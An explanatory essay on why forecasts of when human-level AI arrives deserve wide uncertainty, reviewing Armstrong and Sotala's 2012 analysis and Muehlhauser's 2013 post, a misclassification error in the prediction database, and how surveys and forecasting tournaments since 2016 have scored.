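# The case for very wide uncertainty in AI timeline forecasts

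## What the two reviews argued

A timeline forecast states when human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, will arrive. Other writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their definitions differ. Such forecasts are nearly as old as the computer. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* includes two early examples. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 there would be computers whose answers a questioner could not tell from a person's. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Turing's date was for success at conversation and Simon's was for all work, so they were not quite forecasting the same thing, a problem that recurs throughout the literature.

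The crudest forecasts name a single year, while a probability distribution covers many possible years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. Its 80% interval runs from the year by which arrival is 10% likely to the year by which it is 90% likely (a 70% interval runs from 15% to 85%). For example, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (Katja Grace, 2014) lists, among many others, a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The 80% interval is therefore 122 years long, and the median is much nearer its start than its end.

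Whether such an interval has the right width is a matter of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts that have come due, but human-level AI can arrive only once.

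Two reviews assessed how reliable the published dates were. The first, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), set out to build a "toolbox" for judging predictions about AI and making better ones. Stuart Armstrong, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it with Kaj Sotala, who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute. The second was a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. The institute's stated mission was to see that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence went well, so the date mattered to its staff for practical reasons.

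### Why expertise should help so little

Armstrong and Sotala made much of their case before looking at any data. It starts from the lack of anything to test. Physicists can run experiments and social scientists sometimes can, but anyone dating human-level AI in 2012 was describing a machine that nobody had built or knew how to build. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that any prediction about AI deserves less trust than any prediction in social science. They then took some of this back as "somewhat over-harsh", because a few methods yield interim claims that people can check along the way. For the rest, readers have to lean on expert judgement, and psychologists had already studied which tasks experts are good at. Drawing on work by James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, the two reviewers set out ten pairs of task features. Applied to AI dates, the pairs come out roughly like this:

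| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays still | What they judge keeps changing | Changing: methods, money and hardware all move |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Unclear |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree about it | They disagree, starting with the definition |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict | Hard to predict |
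| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Unique |
| Feedback arrives | No feedback arrives | None, or decades late |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible | Mostly subjective |
| The problem splits into parts | It does not split | It splits in part, but few forecasters tried |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare | Rare in 2012 |

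Armstrong and Sotala counted only one feature of AI forecasting as plainly favourable, which is that people expect and allow errors. They left open whether a forecast of human-level AI is about a thing or about behaviour.

Feedback matters most. Armstrong (2012) described it as "towering above all else" in *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows the result by the next evening, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 70% of the time. Someone who predicted in 1987 that human-level AI would take another 25 years had to wait until 2012 for a single result, perhaps after retiring, so a habit of guessing too early or too late never gets corrected. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions, face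 the same obstacle. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, called them an imperfect fit for long-term questions because they cannot get through many rounds of predicting, checking and improving when each answer takes years.

Disagreement among experts gave the reviewers another reason for doubt. People listen to experts because training and experience are supposed to lead to correct views. Armstrong and Sotala reasoned that if experts with the same training reach opposite views, the training can't explain much of either view. Objective signs of skill, such as a good track record or a willingness to make unambiguous, checkable claims, do not show an outsider who is right in most strong disagreements. Armstrong argued that anyone who confidently names 2040 is claiming that everyone with another date is wrong, and ought to have extraordinary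 evidence for it.

This is a good argument against trusting any one date. It is less useful for measuring ignorance, because two people who name 2030 and 2060 may have different machines in mind. When asked about this after the talk, Armstrong said he had not filtered the predictions by how they defined AI, mainly because there were so few of them.

Making a forecast precise also tends to widen it. "Human-level AI by 2040" may turn out to mean "by 2040, if chips keep improving at the present rate and nobody needs a new idea". The longer version is more likely to be true, and it rules out fewer futures.

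Grace pointed out that the table does not show how much harder AI dates are to forecast than other things, or how accurate forecasts are for a given mix of features. It therefore supports making forecasts wider than people think they should be, but not making them a century wide. Armstrong and Sotala recommended ways for forecasters to give their task more of the favourable features. Forecasters could split the problem up, practise on related tasks that do give feedback, and write their criteria into a simple model, since such models often beat the experts who supplied the criteria. Some forecasters had done such things, but a surprisingly large number had relied on intuition.

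### Steady work and insight

The two reviewers also distinguished "grind", meaning progress that comes from enough people putting in enough work, from insight, a new idea that opens up the problem. Forecasters can use past projects to predict progress that comes from grind. A studio can estimate when its next video game will be finished from how long earlier ones took and how late they ran, and project managers estimate well so long as they are not doing the work themselves. Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is the largest example, with the work of a great many engineers averaging out into a fairly smooth curve. Forecasters have no such record for insight, and in AI nobody could even say which new idea was needed.

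The example in both the paper and the talk was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will solve a problem like that. Armstrong and Sotala thought the conjecture's age hinted that a solution was not close, and they wanted much larger error bars on predictions of insight than on predictions of grind. They allowed that prediction would be somewhat easier if several different insights could each lead to AI, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming so.

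The distinction most weakened an argument that Armstrong summed up as "Moore's law, hence AGI". The forecaster estimates the brain's operations per second or its number of synapses, finds the year in which a computer will match that number, and gives that year as the date for human-level AI. This predicts when the hardware will arrive, which is a matter of grind, but doesn't address how anyone would get from the hardware to a mind. The reviewers thought a forecast based on grind should be trusted only if its author shows that grind is enough, and they did not claim that such forecasts are better in general. They thought whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer, was one of the few proposals that made this case convincingly.

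Later events don't fit the distinction neatly. In the blog post *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls another writer who expected somebody to find a revolutionary "key" to AI. By Aaronson's account, nobody did, and scaling neural networks instead produced better and better capabilities in a way neither of them had expected. That looks a good deal like grind, and it is the best point in favour of the hardware forecasters. But the reviewers had asked for a demonstration that scaling would go so far, and hardly anyone had given one beforehand. Aaronson grants that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was among the few who saw it coming, but still doubts that a sound method lay behind dates "so absurdly precise".

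### Muehlhauser's post

Muehlhauser's post for MIRI, *When Will AI Be Created?*, opens with several press articles. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected AIs as smart as people by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed. This account of the post's argument follows the summary Grace wrote in 2014 for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Informed people's estimates of AI timelines ranged from a few decades to a thousand years, and different time scales call for different policies. Muehlhauser suspected that expert surveys were of little use for narrowing this range because of selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people or statements sampled are not typical. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains that people who are hopeful about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and researchers who think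 human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly.

Two polls in Grace's list suggest how much the choice of respondents might matter. In a 2006 poll called AI@50, 82% of respondents said human-level AI was more than 50 years away or would never arrive. In a poll at AGI-09, a conference for people working on AGI, the median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040. The two groups may have differed in more than optimism, since Grace guessed that many of the AI@50 respondents were not AI experts.

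"Of little use" may still be too strong. Grace tried to measure the bias by comparing public predictions from AGI researchers with those from other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' predictions resembled those of the more optimistic half of the other group. Grace estimated that the total bias was probably no more than a few decades in the median, and acknowledged that the people closest to the work might understand it better. On that estimate, surveys do carry information, but an error of a few decades is enough to move a forecast across Muehlhauser's 30-year line.

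After the surveys, Muehlhauser turned to expert judgement and, like Armstrong and Sotala, appealed to research on what makes people good or bad at prediction. He then considered forecasts based on hardware trends. Human-level AI needs software too, and software looked like the bottleneck. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* shows how popular the hardware method had been. In 1978 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that hardware equal to a human brain would be cheap within ten years, and that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear then if software "kept pace". In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted human-level AI in less than thirty years, largely on hardware trends. Moravec's forecast depended on progress in software, which chip prices can't predict. Extrapolating software progress directly didn't help much either, since software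 often improves in jumps and good measures of it are hard to design.

Events outside AI research made the forecasts even more uncertain. Moore's law might end, researchers might use up the easy discoveries, society might collapse, or the incentives to build AI might change. Even somebody with a perfect model of AI research would have to allow for these possibilities, so better study of the technology cannot remove all of the uncertainty.

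The post also recommended stating forecasts as numbers, naming "signposts" (concrete developments to watch for), breaking the problem into simpler parts, and combining many people's forecasts. In a follow-up post, MIRI (2013) cited the ACE programme of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, as an example of quantification and aggregation in use. Aggregation cancels errors that differ from person to person but not errors that the whole group shares, so averaging the answers of an optimistic group does not correct the selection bias that Muehlhauser complained of.

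### The two conclusions, and a slogan

The two texts are often cited together, but they reach different conclusions. Armstrong and Sotala, who by then had also examined 95 past predictions, found "strong grounds for dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction". They named no years. Their advice is relative to the forecaster's previous estimate and sets no upper limit, so read literally, it applies even to someone whose interval is already two centuries long.

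Muehlhauser argued, in Grace's summary, that nobody should "be confident that human-level AI will take less than 30 years", or equally confident that it will take more than 100. Counted from 2013, those bounds fall in 2043 and 2113. If "confident" means at least 90% sure, forecasters who follow this rule must give more than a 10% chance that human-level AI comes after 2043, and more than a 10% chance that it comes by 2113. The rule is looser than it seems, because a forecaster could follow it with a median of either 2030 or 2150.

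Shortening the conclusion to "neither soon nor never" changes it in two ways. First, the slogan can be read as confidence that AI won't come soon, when the original point was only that we can't be sure it will. That reading turns a refusal to commit into a forecast of the middle of the range. Second, the slogan replaces "more than a hundred years" with "never", and denying "never" is a much weaker claim. Someone certain that human-level AI will arrive in the year 2500 would reject "never" but still break Muehlhauser's rule. Neither text is mainly about "never". Armstrong and Sotala discuss some arguments that AI is impossible, but their conclusion concerns dates. A later restatement, Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is closer to the originals. It recommends "neither short timelines nor long timelines" but a broad distribution, arguing that well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow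 one to be reasonable.

After the talk, an audience member asked Armstrong whether being less certain meant expecting AI later than people commonly thought. He said that the uncertainty should grow in both directions, since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. His own 80% estimate was "something like 5 to 100 years", or about 2017 to 2112 counting from 2012, though he had not fully formalised it.

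Armstrong based part of his case for so wide a range on the work of a colleague, Anders Sandberg, who had simulated the arrival of whole brain emulation under three scenarios and got dates spread over the entire century. Armstrong considered forecasts of brain emulation the best available because they split the problem into parts and explained why no insight was needed. He argued that if the best forecasts were uncertain by about a hundred years, most others should be at least as uncertain. This is a reasonable warning to other forecasters, but it does not establish how wide the range should be for human-level AI in general. Emulation is one of several routes to human-level AI, which arrives when the first route succeeds, and the date of that first success can be less uncertain than the date for any single route.

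## The database of past predictions and the error in its analysis

The rest of Armstrong and Sotala's case came from data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute and collected 257 predictions about AI, starting in 1950. They even counted an argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies as a prediction, and only 95 of the entries addressed when human-level AI would arrive. Very few of those 95 gave a year by which the chance was 50%. Some gave ranges, some were surveys, and some were about a childlike or a superintelligent machine.

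To compare them, Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He listed his rules when he released the spreadsheet, in *AI timeline prediction data* (Armstrong, 2012):

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year.
- For a survey, he took the answer of the median expert.
- For a date for partial AI or superintelligence, with no other estimate, he took the date as it stood. The list had about as many of one as of the other.
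- For phrases such as "within thirty years" or "during this century", he read extracts from the source and made a judgement call.

The first rule is the most damaging to a study of uncertainty because it discards the width of a forecast's range. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes two forecasts that show this. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in "c. 1994 ± 10", which the rule would reduce to 1994. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". The rule would reduce that range to its midpoint, 2229, which doesn't show that McCarthy had allowed for AI as early as 1982.

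The released data still held the original predictions, including ranges, but the 2012 analysis used only the single years, so it cannot show whether forecasters' own ranges were too narrow. Its evidence for wider uncertainty is that forecasters disagreed, but the midpoint rule can also create disagreement. AI Impacts pointed out that somebody who expects AI "in about 100 years" and somebody who expects it "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates fifty years apart, though the rule could place their predictions that far apart.

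Armstrong acknowledged how much judgement this took, and asked readers to work out their own dates for comparison. The 95 predictions include one he made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. It is classed as a non-expert's prediction, and he said he no longer stood by it.

### What the 2012 analysis found

Armstrong and Sotala reported that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. They called this strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. That is a fair judgment of individual experts, since two predictions fifty years apart can't both be close to the truth, but the spread doesn't show whether the forecasts are useful when combined.

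They also tested two popular beliefs about how people choose their dates. The first was the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect an exciting technology to arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, coined the name in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds into computers, and had compared the dates with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. Kelly heard that the years matched in every case, but nobody kept the data.

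The law fits predictions of human-level AI poorly. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong 2012) reports a smaller check in which Sotala kept one prediction per person and assumed that people live to 80. Six of 37 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's death, and the rest ranged from 41 years before it to 184 years after it. AI Impacts later found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. If people were placing AI at the end of their own lives, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older predictors would give much shorter waits. The law may still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which might save the predictor's life, whereas human-level AI would not obviously do so.

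The other belief was that AI is always about twenty years away. The suggested motive is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too far off to be proved wrong during the predictor's career. The data gave this belief some support. Of 62 "expert" predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for that range. They were more troubled by how similar the two groups looked, which hinted that experts and non-experts were choosing dates through the same psychological process. They judged the similarity by eye because, as Armstrong explained in the comments on his post, a formal test on so little data would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty".

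Forecasts could cluster around twenty years without any bias, though. Any set of forecasts has to peak somewhere, and people who think the technology is a few decades off will often say twenty years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found weak evidence that people tend to name dates around twenty years ahead, and little evidence that a bias was the cause.

### The comparison with failed predictions

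By 2012, the dates given in 15 of the predictions had passed. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far in advance these had been made and saw "an uncanny similarity" to the rest. They concluded that current predictions could well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

This comparison shows less than it seems to. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the failed predictions were the ones with dates before then, whatever the reasoning behind them. Recent predictions could also fail only if their waits were much shorter. One made in 1960 could fail with a wait of fifty years, but one made in 1995 could fail only with a wait of under about 17 years. If two people had used the same method in 1995 and predicted waits of 15 and 20 years, only the first would be among the failures.

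Armstrong did notice that the failed group had no very long waits. He attributed this to the early forecasters, because nobody in the database before the 1990s had predicted a wait of more than fifty years. He added that early doubters tended to call AI impossible rather than give a date. Sotala objected in the comments that he remembered a survey from the 1970s or 1980s in which some experts had said more than fifty years, and that counting each survey as one prediction had left out those answers.

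It is fairer to compare new predictions with all the old ones, including those that have not failed. AI Impacts did this in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, splitting the predictions at the year 2000. The correlation between the date of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI was only 0.13. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that forecasters were not learning much as the years passed, but the evidence is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another and would probably look alike anyway.

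The oldest predictions do stand out. All six from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1.6%, the same as getting six heads in a row.

### The misread column

The best-remembered finding was that experts did no better than amateurs. In May 2016 Grace published a correction, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed with it.

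Grace had noticed that the public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It did have columns for the method behind each prediction, such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or the outside view (reasoning from similar past cases). One of these columns was "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, a mark there meant either that an expert had offered a bare intuition or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. The column was marked for 62 predictions and blank for 33, exactly the sizes of the two groups in the paper. Somebody had mistaken this column for a record of who was an expert.

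As a result, Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups, as "experts" when they gave no reasons and as "non-experts" when they did. These repeat entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, but other classifications were also odd. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

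Grace found only about ten obviously dubious entries among the 95, with another 30 dubious for other reasons, and thought the column's labels were fairly closely related to real expertise. But the relation was too loose to conclude much about experts from the result. Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly and run the comparison again, so the correction does not show whether experts predict better than other people.

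Armstrong contributed a new breakdown to Grace's post, using four groups that AI Impacts had created based on people's research and activities. The last column below gives AI Impacts' median dates for predictions since 2000.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
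| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong and Sotala had written that no category of predictors stood out from the crowd. With this grouping, some do stand out in the dates they give, though not necessarily in accuracy. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still had a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years. That seems to overstate the tendency among AI researchers outside AGI, since nearly as many of them predicted more than 75 years as predicted 10 to 25. The original paper also used a narrower window of 16 to 25 years, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly. The groups are tiny, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts counted 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers since 2000, with six people in each of the remaining groups.

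### Who makes public predictions

AI Impacts edited the database before analysing it. It removed survey summaries, duplicates, predictions that one person had repeated within ten years, and entries that were not really about general AI, and added a few predictions that the original search had missed. This cut the total from 95 predictions to 65 but did not change the median of Armstrong's single-year estimates, which stayed at 2030.

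The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the best evidence in the data for selection bias. AI Impacts treated the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the size of this bias, since better knowledge may explain part of them. The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and the rest of AI, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers' predictions were older, which would also make their predicted dates earlier.

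A second distortion comes from which predictions get published. People who expect AI in ten years have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect it in a hundred. The people collecting predictions can add to this distortion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a public bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database recorded Kurzweil's bet that one would as a prediction, but left out Kapor's bet that none would. To estimate the size of such effects, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer because someone asked them. The surveys gave later dates in about half of the comparisons, and AI Impacts estimated the overall difference in medians at less than a decade.

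### Did experts always say "soon"?

Sotala was probably remembering a survey published in 1973 by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher. It went to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI in 1972, and asked how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence. Sotala reported the answers in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), which Armstrong posted for him. Nobody chose five years, one person chose ten years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years.

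The median answer was therefore fifty years, at a time when AI researchers were supposedly promising the moon. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that this was a longer wait than almost every later survey had found. Almost three quarters of the respondents had given answers that time had not yet proved wrong. There were 63 of them, against only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the whole database, so if the two disagree it is the famous optimists who look like outliers. Yet Armstrong's survey rule had turned all 63 into one data point. (The survey even seems to have gone in twice, since a second entry appears to be another paper's report of the same poll.)

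The survey offered only five options, so somebody who thought 35 years might have ticked 50. Michie's paper gives little detail about the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Despite these weaknesses, the survey is still good enough to refute the claim that experts have said "twenty years" every year since the field began. Sotala concluded from it, more cautiously, that mainstream experts may be more pessimistic than those who volunteer predictions.

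Muehlhauser reached a similar view by reading histories of AI and looking up the famous quotations. The early optimism was real, but people often exaggerate it. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, would come in 1978. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The best-known quotation, from a 1970 *Life* article by Darrach, is Minsky's supposed promise of a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald" and claims that a robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

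Muehlhauser also thought that Herbert Simon's prediction about "any work a man can do", which he traces to 1960, is less clear in context, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. This correction is weaker than the one about Minsky, because people can have a comparative advantage at some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon may therefore have meant just what he seemed to mean.

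By the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to be cautious. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI in the database between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computer power. The excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems, commercial programs that encoded specialists' knowledge in a narrow field. The database has so few predictions from these two decades that it can hardly show what experts "always" said.

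The database is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser attributed about 70% of the 65 predictions in the edited version to three groups: five to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 to people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the predictions had ties to the same circles, and Muehlhauser suspected that people who knew the machine learning community better would have found a rather different set. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the data.

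Some of the findings survive all this:

- Public predictions of human-level AI disagree by decades, so many of them must be wrong by decades.
- The Maes-Garreau law does not fit them.
- Dates around twenty years ahead are somewhat more common than others, mainly among AGI researchers and futurists, but nobody has shown that this is a bias.
- Public predictions probably run early, because of who makes them and which ones get published.

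## How forecasts made since 2013 have fared

Armstrong, Sotala and Muehlhauser had almost no forecasts with known outcomes to score. Since then, researchers have run surveys and tournaments that ask for probabilities on nearer events, such as a benchmark score or a medal in a mathematics contest, and many of those events now have outcomes. Forecasts of the date of human-level AI still have no outcome that everybody accepts.

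### Nearer milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023, estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and counted ten that were.

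Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had multiplied every predicted wait by 1.5, and 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5, so their forecasts were not much too early or too late overall. Levermore thought they also had some idea of which tasks would come first, because shuffling the dates among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. That skill was modest, because giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although the 31% is the share of tasks achieved (10 of 32) and was known only in hindsight. Text generation and coding came faster than the researchers had expected, while game playing and robotics came more slowly.

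Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one, did less well. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament there with 111 questions on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The combined forecast only narrowly beat chance, despite prize money. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers, but these errors cancelled out, so Prieto found no overall bias. Prieto doubted that computing power and the number of papers were good measures of AI progress, since some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

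The largest misses come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. The tournament also asked about three AI benchmarks, and scores on all three rose much further than most participants expected. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four misses, so they were not independent.

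The same people expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but it did not beat that rule either. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's advice to use simple models.

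People who already expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
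| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
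| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this enthusiastic group underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting revenue figure was a few months out of date, but Epoch AI estimated that this explained only part of the underestimate.

Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, has AI taking over the work of AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A second self-assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put it at 70% to 90% by August 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the second leaves out some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

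The latest surprises have mostly been in the other direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025. About a year later, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. The experts were right that this was more likely than not, but a 60% chance spread evenly over the years to 2040 is only about 4% a year.

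Unlike the old database, these results provide evidence about whether people's own ranges were wide enough. The Olympiad forecast is one example. Prieto also found that when a Metaculus forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles would have been four times as common as outcomes below the 10th. A test on all 69 questions together did not detect this problem, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it points to ranges that were too narrow even over a few years and with plenty of data to extrapolate.

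### From milestones to the final date

Accuracy on benchmark questions does not seem to help much in identifying who is right about human-level AI. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected it by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on the 2025 questions. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter, and so differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the risk of long-run catastrophe were also all close to zero. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-range forecasters are also good long-range ones and found none either way.

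Researchers' forecasts for individual tasks are only loosely connected to their forecasts for human-level AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. Of the 18 task forecasts they compared with those from 2016, 15 had moved later, yet the forecast date for human-level AI had moved earlier.

The median for that date went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then dropped 13 years, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two. The 2023 survey was also much larger, with 2,778 respondents instead of 738, and drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues held similar views to the rest. A 13-year shift in little more than a year would be a problem for anyone who had been sure of a date near 2060, but less of a problem for the 2022 group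 as a whole, whose combined forecast already gave a 10% chance by 2029.

Other groups have given very different dates. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the dates from the 2022 tournament. The careers charity 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the Metaculus forecast, whose median was once 50 years away. The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

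| Forecasters | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | One system passes four set tests | 2060 |
| Experts, 2022 | One system passes four set tests | 2046 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
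| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

### How much the wording matters

The dates in the first two rows of the table are 69 years apart, but both come from the same survey. Grace and colleagues got the earlier date by asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They got the later one by asking when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. For both questions, they told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

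Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a specific job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date. The gap was over sixty years in all three surveys, so it isn't the result of one unusual sample.

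A smaller change in how the question was asked also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed numbers of years ahead, and their answers reached 50% at 34 years. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

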